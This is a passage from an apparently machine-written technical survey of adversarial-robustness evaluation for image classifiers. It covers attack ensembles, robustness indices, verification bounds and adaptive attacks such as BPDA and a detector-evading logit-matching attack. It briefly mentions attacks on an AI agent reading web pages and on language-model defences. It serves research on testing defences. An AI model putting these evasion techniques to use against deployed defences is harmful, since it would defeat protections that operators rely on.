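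Liu and colleagues report a much larger drop when AutoAE built an ensemble for the top l-infinity model, which left 46.3% robust accuracy instead of 66.53%. The 46.3% figure is almost certainly a mistake, because the ensemble consisted of four familiar gradient-based attacks. Xie and colleagues later ran 17 attacks on the same network, including close relatives of all four, and together these left 66.52%.

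A more serious weakness appears when models have masked gradients. AutoAE's pool had no black-box attack, but adding Square Attack would probably have made no difference. Square Attack breaks so few new images per query on an ordinary network that the greedy rule would leave it out. The resulting ensemble would then overstate the robustness of any later model whose evaluation needs Square Attack, such as the ResNet-18 with masked gradients that Melis and colleagues tested.

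One remedy is to build the ensemble using several models, including some with masked gradients. An average of submodular success rates is submodular, so the 63% guarantee would apply to the average over those models. But someone would still have to choose the models, and an attack that helps on only one of them would raise the average only slightly.

### Searching for chains of attacks

Mao and colleagues had automated the choice of attacks two years earlier with Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), which searches for chains of attacks in which each attack starts from the previous one's output. The search selects the attacks and their order, and sets each attack's number of steps and maximum perturbation size.

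The full pool has 32 entries: six l-infinity attacks, six l2 attacks, 19 attacks without a distance limit, and one that does nothing, which lets the search produce shorter chains. Even just the six l-infinity attacks and the one that does nothing, with eight lengths and eight perturbation sizes, give 448 choices for each position, or about 90 million chains of three.

Mao and colleagues search this space with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random chains and scores each by the number of images it makes the network misclassify, minus a penalty for the steps it uses. It then recombines the better chains, changes them randomly and scores the new generation. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the best of 100 random chains reduced robust accuracy to 52.09%. After three days on one graphics processor, the genetic algorithm found a chain that reduced it to 49.18%,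 slightly below AutoAttack's 49.25%.

That chain runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25 and an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss for 125. Mao and colleagues found it on one network and reused it on six other CIFAR-10 defences. On all seven networks, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.68 points lower than under AutoAttack. On two ImageNet networks, it was about two points lower. They tested 11 defences in total. They describe CAA as six times faster than AutoAttack because it needs 800 gradient evaluations per image, while AutoAttack needs 4,850 by their count. The figure for CAA excludes the search, which matters less if evaluators reuse the chain many times.

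#### Why the proof fails for chains

The proof of diminishing returns assumes that whether an attack breaks an image does not depend on the other attacks in the ensemble. In a chain, it does depend on them, because each attack starts from the previous attack's output. Suppose attacks S and F each break none of 100 images when they start from the originals, but F breaks 20 when it starts from the output of S. Adding F to an empty chain gains nothing, while adding it to a chain that contains S gains 20 images. This violates submodularity, which requires the gain from adding F to shrink or stay the same when the chain already contains other attacks.

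In this example, a greedy search would stop with an empty chain because neither attack gains anything in the first round.

Mao and colleagues found that attacks which are almost useless alone can be strong in sequence. They tested two leading defences from a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles under attacks with no distance limit. Both defences kept nearly 100% accuracy against image corruptions, rotations and SPSA run separately, but accuracy fell to around zero under chains of the same attacks. One chain that the search found adds fog to the image twice and then runs SPSA. Part of its success may come from altering the image more than any single attack does.

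Submodularity holds again if an evaluator treats each complete chain as a single attack, because a chain with fixed random seeds either breaks an image or does not. AutoAE could then build an ensemble of chains. However, it would first have to run every chain in its pool, which is impossible with 90 million chains, so the evaluator would still need a search like Mao and colleagues' to pick the candidates.

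#### Chains compared with ensembles

Mao and colleagues also searched for the best ensemble from their l-infinity pool, with the same 800 gradient evaluations as the chain. The chain left robust accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than this ensemble did on all seven CIFAR-10 networks. This suggests that some images are easier to break when starting from a point another attack has already reached.

Liu and colleagues, however, found that AutoAE's ensemble usually did better than CAA's chains. Of the 13 defences for which they had results from both methods, the ensemble left lower accuracy on nine, the chain on one, and the two tied on three. The comparison favoured CAA in one respect, because it used a separate chain for each defence while AutoAE used one ensemble for each distance. But the two methods chose from different pools of attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining.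 CAA also leaves more decisions to its user, who has to set the maximum chain length and the penalty for extra steps.

### Learning while the attack runs

AutoAE and CAA can fix their choices before being run on the model under test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, a different group from AutoAE's) instead adjusts the attack during the test. Its method, A3, uses a single gradient-based attack with many restarts. It uses early successes to choose where later restarts begin, and stops attacking images on which it seems unlikely to succeed.

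The starting points build on an earlier method called ODI. ODI draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. It then takes a few steps that raise the logits of classes with positive weights and lower the others, and the attack itself starts from the resulting image. This gives more varied model outputs than adding random noise to the pixels.

The A3 researchers examined 11 defences and found that the weights behind successful attacks were not evenly spread. On some models, attacks tended to succeed after a start that lowered the correct class's logit, as one would expect. On others, they tended to succeed after a start that raised it, and the researchers suspect that these latter models mask their gradients.

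A3 therefore draws random weights for its first run and, for each class, adds up the weights that led to a success. In later restarts, it draws a weight for the correct class between −0.1 and 0.5 if that class's sum is positive, or between −0.5 and 0.1 if it is negative. It gives one other class, chosen at random, a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the sign of that class's sum. The remaining weights stay random.

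To check that the direction matters, the researchers also reversed it. On a network trained with adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with learned ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. But on seven of the 11 defences, learning the direction lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Before each restart, A3 also ranks the images by how close the highest-scoring wrong class is to overtaking the correct one, and drops those furthest from an error. It drops none at first, then 10% more with each restart until it has dropped 90%, and finally up to 97%. Over the same restarts, the runs lengthen from 25 iterations to 50. The ranking works because images that the attack will eventually succeed on tend to rise in it. After 100 iterations of a trial attack, these images were in the top 60%, and with more iterations they moved into the top 5% or the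 top 0.1%.

This divides compute among images, whereas AutoAE divides it among attacks. An image dropped by mistake counts as robust, so such errors can only raise the measured robust accuracy, which remains a valid upper bound. But each image's result now depends on the other images in the test, because they affect its starting directions and its rank.

A3 reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on every one of nearly 50 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by about 0.1 points on average. It needed 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The saving was much smaller on several models whose published robustness was badly inflated. A3 used only 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes on one such model, trained with feature scattering. The method also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams, where the organisers ran the attacks on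 their own platform.

### Stronger single attacks as an alternative

Evaluators could also put the effort into improving one attack. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) changes only how the target classes are chosen. AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT takes the top 100 and estimates how near each one is by dividing the gap between the logits by the size of the gap's gradient. FAB uses a similar ratio but recomputes it at every iteration, while MALT computes it once, on the unaltered image. APGD with the DLR loss then attacks the nine classes that seem nearest. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded with the classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

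MALT needs 1,900 forward and backward passes for an image that withstands the whole test, about a fifth as many as AutoAttack. Across nine models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT's robust accuracies were between 0 and 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack's. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. Looking beyond the top 100 classes made no difference on the ImageNet model they checked. On CIFAR-10, MALT could not improve the choice of targets, because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

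Xie and colleagues needed a fast attack to test ImageNet models on a million images, which could take AutoAttack nearly ten billion passes for each model. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) uses their probability-difference loss. It first optimizes only one of the two probabilities, then the difference. PMA takes 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On 29 highly ranked RobustBench models, robust accuracy under PMA was at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack, and PMA matched or beat AutoAttack on three of them.

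Even so, combining PMA with a second attack helped. Xie and colleagues paired it with each of 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models, and targeted APGD was the best partner. On all 29 models, this pair left robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's larger ensemble, and took a quarter of the time. The two attacks complement each other, so together they did better than a single strong attack.

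Xie and colleagues also added all 16 attacks to PMA one after another. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 71.10% under PMA alone and 71.00% under all 17 attacks, and the last ten attacks broke no new images. Only one of the ten models ended more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's figure. That model combines several networks, and its robust accuracy fell from 68.43% under PMA to 67.07% under all 17 attacks. The attacks are mostly variants of PGD with different losses and step rules, so this experiment is better evidence about adding similar attacks than about adding different ones.

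For highly ranked models, a better attack or a well-chosen pair can replace AutoAttack at a fraction of the compute. There is much less evidence that this works on an unfamiliar defence, because the models in both groups' tests had already withstood AutoAttack. MALT and PMA also depend on gradients, so an evaluator who suspects gradient masking could add Square Attack on the images that survive the other attacks. PMA, targeted APGD and Square Attack together would use roughly three quarters of AutoAttack's compute.

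## How close an ensemble comes to the true worst case

If a model has 60% robust accuracy against an attack ensemble, its true robust accuracy may be close to 60%, or it may be 50% because every attack in the ensemble missed the same adversarial examples. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the measurement alone, but can lower the upper bound by running a much larger pool of attacks and raise the lower bound by proving that some inputs have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

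### Robustness curves and the attack frontier

Let d_a(x) be the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that attack a finds for input x, or 0 if the model gets x wrong without an attack. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against perturbation size:

$$\rho_a(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\,[\,d_a(x_i)>\varepsilon\,]$$

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and falls as ε grows. AutoAttack estimates one point on it, at a fixed ε. Like any measured robust accuracy, a measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

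The attack frontier is the best result of any attack in a pool A, input by input:

$$d_*(x)=\min_{a\in A} d_a(x)$$

Its robustness curve is the lowest that any combination of attacks from the pool can produce.

### Scoring an attack against the frontier

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use the frontier to score individual attacks. They measure the area under an attack's robustness curve, up to the size ε_min at which the frontier's curve reaches zero:

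$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A stronger attack has a smaller area. The score, which Scionis and colleagues later named the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{AUREC}_*}$$

An attack that never succeeds within ε_min has an area of ρ(0)ε_min and scores 0, while one that matches the frontier on every input scores 1.

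Suppose two attacks find these distances, in units of 1/255, on four images that the model classifies correctly:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6.50 | 82% |
| Attack B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 6.25 | 88% |
| Frontier | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5.75 | 100% |

The area is the average distance, except that distances above ε_min (here 10) count as 10. For attack A, the index is (10 − 6.50)/(10 − 5.75), or 82%.

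A few very robust images can push every attack's score towards 100%, so a difference of one point may matter. For example, if both attacks had needed a distance of 40 on image 4, A's index would have been 97%, even though it would still have missed the frontier by the same amounts on images 2 and 3.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the best attack scored 98.4% for l0, 93.2% for l1, 92.9% for l2 and 97.6% for l-infinity. No attack reached 100% for any distance, so other attacks could still improve on the best one's result.

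An attack's implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. For l1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, and ran out of queries before it had tried smaller budgets.

### Building ensembles for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues used the index to build ensembles. Their program works greedily, like AutoAE, but at each step it adds the queries that most raise the average index per query. It chooses from seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work for every distance. One of the seven is a new version of APGD that adjusts the perturbation budget for each image as it runs, shrinking it after a success and expanding it otherwise. The program can also add runs of the attacks from random starting points or towards any of the nine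 highest-scoring wrong classes.

For each distance, the program produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before. Scionis and colleagues built them using 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The average index on the new models was always within 0.4 points of that on the original 17, so the division of queries transferred well.

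On the 13 new models, the 12,000-query ensembles compared with AutoAttack as follows:

| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AOI, AutoAttack | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Average AOI, ensemble | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Models on which the ensemble's AOI was at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models on which its robust accuracy at the reference budget was at least as low | 10 | 13 | 5 |
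| Average change in robust accuracy at the reference budget, in points | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

The reference budgets are those evaluators typically use with AutoAttack, such as 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10. For l0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the ensemble's index was between 98.1% and 99.8% on every new model.

AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The resulting error could matter for l-infinity, where the two average indices differ by only 0.34 points.

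AutoAttack is the better choice for measuring only l-infinity robust accuracy at the reference budget. It gave a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13 models, by up to 0.9 points, and used about 5,100 queries per image on average instead of 12,000. The comparison favours AutoAttack in one respect, because Scionis and colleagues optimised their ensembles for the whole curve rather than that one point.

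For l1, the ensemble's advantage at the reference budget depends on extra compute. AutoAttack beat the 4,000-query ensemble on 11 of the 13 models with about 1,600 queries on average. It uses fewer queries because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds, while a minimum-norm attack has to continue in case a smaller perturbation exists.

The result is strongest for l2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the reference budget, using roughly the same compute on average. On one ImageNet model, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%.

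However, none of the 13 models was trained against l2 perturbations. Five of the 17 models used for construction were, and on those the 12,000-query ensemble and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points. All the l2 improvements in both groups were on models trained against l-infinity perturbations. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the frontier on models trained for the distance under test, and less reliable on models trained for a different one.

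### Rankings that change with the budget

A more accurate attack doesn't settle which of two models is more robust, because their true robustness curves can cross. At an l2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the network that Maini and colleagues trained against three kinds of perturbation has 58.9%. The order reverses at some larger budget.

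Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each of the ten budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. The CIFAR-10 group mixes models trained for different distances, which probably makes changes in rank more common than among models trained for the same one. The number of places moved is also a poor measure of the differences in robust accuracy, since models with nearly equal accuracy can swap places over a few images.

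To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It compares each model with a defence frontier, an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model in the group. If d_E(x; f) is the distance that ensemble E finds on model f, then

$$d_{\mathrm{def}}(x)=\max_f d_E(x;f),\qquad \mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{AUREC}_E(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\mathrm{def}}}$$

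Both areas run up to the size at which the defence frontier reaches zero, so the index is the model's average distance divided by the frontier's average distance. If one model has distances of 2, 6 and 10 on three images and another has 4, 5 and 6, the frontier's distances are 4, 6 and 10. The first model's index is 6/6.67, or 90%, and the second's is 5/6.67, or 75%.

Ranking models by DOI can change which one comes first. On CIFAR-10, the network by Gowal and colleagues is more than a percentage point less robust than the two best models at the l-infinity budget of 8/255, yet it has the highest l-infinity DOI, 87.7% against 83.8% for the runner-up. Under l2, it ranks 16th of 20.

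The DOI gives equal weight to equal stretches of the curve, so using it still involves a choice about which budgets matter. In the index, robustness to large perturbations can offset weakness to the small ones that a user cares about, and sufficiently large perturbations may change what an image shows. The index also depends on which other models are in the group.

A model's DOI, unlike its measured robust accuracy, can rise as the attack improves. When the query budget increased from 4,000 to 12,000, the l0 DOI of Maini and colleagues' network rose from 60.8% to 64.6%, because the extra queries lowered the defence frontier proportionally more than the network's own distances. The ranking of the models was more stable, staying the same at all three query budgets for six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance.

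### Rejecting a model early

The three ensembles are nested, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and needs to extend the same run only if the result is unclear, such as when the curves for the candidate and the established model cross or lie close together. In the example from section 2, 4,000 queries were enough to reject Maini and colleagues' network when it was compared with Gowal and colleagues' established model under l-infinity distance.

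A similar shortcut works for the areas under the two curves. If the candidate's area is already much smaller, its average robustness can't reach the other model's, although the candidate might still be better at some budgets.

This procedure shows that the candidate can't beat the established model's measured result. It doesn't prove that the candidate is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it. Proving which model is more robust requires a lower bound on the better model's robustness.

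### How far the frontier lies from the truth

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their frontier is an empirical estimate and depends on the pool. If every attack in the pool fails in the same way, the frontier is too high and each attack can still score close to 100%. The pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so they warn that it doesn't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. Adding black-box attacks would be straightforward, because the frontier depends only on the distance each attack finds. Constructing the frontier also requires running the whole pool on the reference models, and the budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 queries don't include those runs.

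On small networks, researchers can compare a pool of attacks with the exact answer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used the MIPVerify solver to find the true minimum l-infinity distance. They tested 18 combinations of architecture, dataset and training method, using about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their pool contained six attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, plus uniform random noise.

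The smallest distance the pool found averaged 4.09% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. The error was less than 1/255, the smallest pixel change an ordinary image file can store, for 79.8% of the MNIST images and 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. Much faster attack settings gave similar averages of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

Even a small error in distance affects the reported robust accuracy. If an ensemble overestimates every distance by 2%, the robust accuracy it reports at 8/255 is the true robust accuracy at about 7.84/255. For a model that loses four points of robust accuracy for each additional 1/255, the reported figure would be about 0.6 points too high.

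Marro and Lombardi also measured how well the pool's distances predicted the true ones, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear prediction. Larger pools did better, with diminishing returns. On MNIST, the best three attacks reached an R² of 0.988 and all seven reached 0.992. Dropping the fast gradient sign method and random noise made almost no difference.

These networks had at most about 80,000 parameters and classified no more than 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver didn't find the exact minimum, and attacks may do worst on those cases. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. They also proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which use a common type of neuron that replaces negative values with zero. There is therefore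 probably no exact method that is fast on every such network.

### Lower bounds from formal verification

A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a model's answer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the range each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest possible logit, the image is provably safe.

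The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the ranges of the class scores overlap and the proof fails, even if no adversarial example exists.

Stronger verifiers keep track of some of these connections and split hard problems into cases, which can take exponential time. Verified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. Together with an attack ensemble E, it brackets the true robust accuracy R:

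$$R_{\mathrm{verified}}\le R\le R_E$$

The gap is the share of images for which the evaluator has neither a proof nor an adversarial example. Proofs from different verifiers combine the same way attacks do, because one valid proof is enough to show that the model is robust on an image.

The MNIST network from section 1 has a robust accuracy between 93.32% (verified) and 93.96% (under AutoAttack), which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's training method, which calculates bounds on the logits during training and penalises the worst case they allow. The network therefore learns weights that keep the bounds tight.

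The upper bound is this tight only because of Square Attack. On its own, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 93.97%, while the best of the three gradient-based attacks that Croce and Hein ran left it at 94.88%. An ensemble of only those three attacks could have looked complete and still missed dozens of adversarial examples.

The lower bound depends just as much on the choice of verification method. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network using interval bounds, then verified it with three methods at a budget of 0.3. Interval bounds proved 89.3% of the images safe, CROWN proved 34.7%, and a third method proved 2.2%, although the last two usually give tighter bounds. A low verified accuracy may therefore mean only that the verifier doesn't suit the network.

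### When the two bounds meet and when they don't

Recent results show how much the gap depends on training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. In each pair, one network had ordinary adversarial training, and the other learned from it while also minimising a loss based on interval bounds.

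| Dataset and l-infinity budget | AutoAttack, adversarial training | Verified, training with bounds | AutoAttack, training with bounds | Gap in points, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
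| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

For the adversarially trained networks, the paper gives a verified accuracy of about zero. The true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 could therefore be almost anywhere between 0% and 72.41%. The estimate of zero is rough because the verifier was tried on only the first ten images, for up to 1,000 seconds each. It could plausibly fail on all ten even if it could prove robustness for as many as a quarter of all images.

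On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the network trained with bounds is certain to be more robust, because its robust accuracy is at least 93.98% and the adversarially trained network's is at most 93.83%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network appears more robust, with 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.69%, but this is not certain without a useful lower bound on its robust accuracy. It is also much more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.55% compared with 53.69%, so choosing the network whose robustness is easy to prove would mean giving up about 20 percentage points of accuracy on those images.

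Verification also gets harder as the budget grows. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for l0 perturbations, which may change a few pixels by any amount. It settled 99.8% of the cases it attempted when three pixels could change, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. In a 28-by-28 image, there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five.

These methods mostly cannot handle the models that attack benchmarks rank highest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with two CIFAR-10 vision transformers, which have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier has 100 seconds per image, and the perturbation budget is 1/255. RobustBench uses a budget eight times as large and ranks networks with as many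 as 94 layers.

A verified figure can also be wrong because of bugs in the verifier. Running the model is enough to confirm an adversarial example, but it is hard to check a verifier's claim that none exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests such claims on networks trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs but withstand attacks elsewhere, so ordinary attacks tend to miss the planted errors. Its 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma used and which won the 2026 competition.

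Rounding can also make the upper bound uncertain, especially for minimum-norm attacks, whose adversarial examples lie very close to the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample near the boundary may count as an error in one implementation of a network but not in another. The competition therefore checks every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If one violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to refute another tool's proof.

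## Fixed ensembles and attacks designed for one defence

Comparing an ensemble with a larger pool of attacks can't reveal an error that the whole pool shares. Shared errors are most likely on unusual defences, because these can disrupt, by design or by accident, something that all the attacks rely on, such as the gradient. Many researchers therefore think that a high score under a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack isn't enough to establish robustness, and that an evaluator also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for the defence under test.

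### The argument against fixed tests

A high score shows only that certain known attacks failed, and a defence can make those attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers also use the same public test to develop and select defences, so published defences are more likely than defences in general to pass without being robust.

Suppose research groups try 100 new defences. None of them adds any robustness, but five happen to disrupt AutoAttack. The other 95 get low scores, and nobody publishes them. AutoAttack's scores are correct for 95% of the defences, but every published score is wrong.

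This selection can happen in good faith. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used AutoAttack's two APGD attacks as a quick test during development, then the full ensemble for the final evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models, where defences that report near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

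The failure of an adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness than the failure of a fixed attack, because the adaptive attack's designer has studied the defence and tried to get around the most likely reason a weak defence would appear robust. Neither failure proves robustness, since both kinds of attack give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Some types of defence are also more likely than others to disrupt attacks without adding robustness. On RobustBench, the lowest known robust accuracy is more than 0.13 percentage points below AutoAttack's estimate for only five of 98 models. These models are mostly ordinary networks with adversarial training, so the argument for attacks designed for one defence applies mainly to defences that add new components.

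Inventors who write adaptive attacks against their own defences have little incentive to make those attacks strong. A fixed test with no settings to adjust is harder for them to weaken.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Low accuracy under AutoAttack shows that a defence isn't robust, but high accuracy shows only that the defence is worth testing further. The dispute is therefore mainly about papers that evaluate a defence with AutoAttack alone.

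### Thirteen defences broken by hand

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of a model without the defence.

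Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and put most of their effort into the loss. Researchers proposing defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had also chosen an inconsistent loss, meaning that maximising it does not necessarily produce an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could fail.

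They picked defences to illustrate different ideas, so their 13 out of 13 result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. They did report every defence they initially chose. Croce and Hein had not yet published AutoAttack, so the results are evidence against poorly adapted tests in general rather than against AutoAttack.

One of the 13 defences does allow a comparison with AutoAttack: the defence by Xiao and colleagues from section 4, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss near an image and found plateaus separated by jumps, with several jumps within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one.

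Their attack instead estimated the average slope over a region about as wide as the perturbation budget, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. That is two million samples per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence to 0.16%, although the defence's inventors had reported 50.0%. AutoAttack left 18.50% robust accuracy on a network with the same defence. Adversarial training alone gives far more than 0.16%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

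### Non-differentiable steps and stand-in gradients

Many defences process the image before the network sees it, for example by rounding pixel values or compressing the file. Write t for this step and h for the network. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack needs is

$$\nabla_x L = J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(h(u),y)\Big|_{u=t(x)}$$

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of t. For rounding, J_t is zero almost everywhere, so the whole gradient is zero.

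Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps t in the forward pass but replaces J_t with J_g, the Jacobian of a differentiable function g that approximates t. If t only cleans up the image, g(x) = x often works. J_g is then the identity matrix, so the attack uses the network's gradient at the processed image.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and one pixel has a value of 0.53. The network receives 0.5, and plain PGD leaves the pixel unchanged because its gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attack can estimate that a higher value would raise the loss, so it moves the pixel to 0.56, which is within the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The network now receives 0.6, so the rounding has turned a change of 0.03 into one of 0.1.

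The choice of stand-in can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) attacked a network with the thermometer encoding from section 1. Robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity as the stand-in and 3.7% with a small two-layer network trained to imitate the encoding. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best.

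JPEG compression still appears as a defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on an AI agent that reads web-shop pages as images. Accuracy was 40.0% (95% interval 28.3% to 51.7%) against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% (1.7% to 16.7%) against one who used BPDA. The samples were small, but the intervals don't overlap.

### Detectors

A detector rejects images that look adversarial, so an attack has to fool the detector as well as the classifier. AutoAttack has no component designed to fool both.

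A detector by Roth and colleagues, also among the 13 defences, adds random noise δ to the image and checks how far the predicted class's lead shrinks. For predicted class y and another class i, it computes

$$D_i(x)=\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

and rejects the image if this drop exceeds a threshold for any i. Some invented numbers illustrate why standard attacks fail:

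| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Adversarial example from a minimum-norm attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |

PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, and noise then reduces that confidence. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, and noise pushes the image back across it. The inventors had also tried PGD averaged over the noise, but that attack still produces overconfident examples.

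Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image imitate an ordinary one. They took an unaltered image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The detector's inventors had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to work less well if the underlying classifier is adversarially trained, because its logits are harder to control.

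Fixed attacks remain common in tests of detectors. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports tests of a new detector on seven standard attacks, with AutoAttack at its default settings apart from the budget. Such tests measure how well a detector recognises examples from those attacks, but an attacker who knows about the detector would produce different examples.

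### Computation at test time and diffusion purification

Some defences run a small optimisation on every image they classify. The anti-adversary layer, by Motasem Alfarra and colleagues, takes the network's first prediction, shifts the image to make the network more confident in that prediction, and then classifies the shifted image. A gradient-based attack has to differentiate through this optimisation, which takes a lot of computation and often gives inaccurate gradients.

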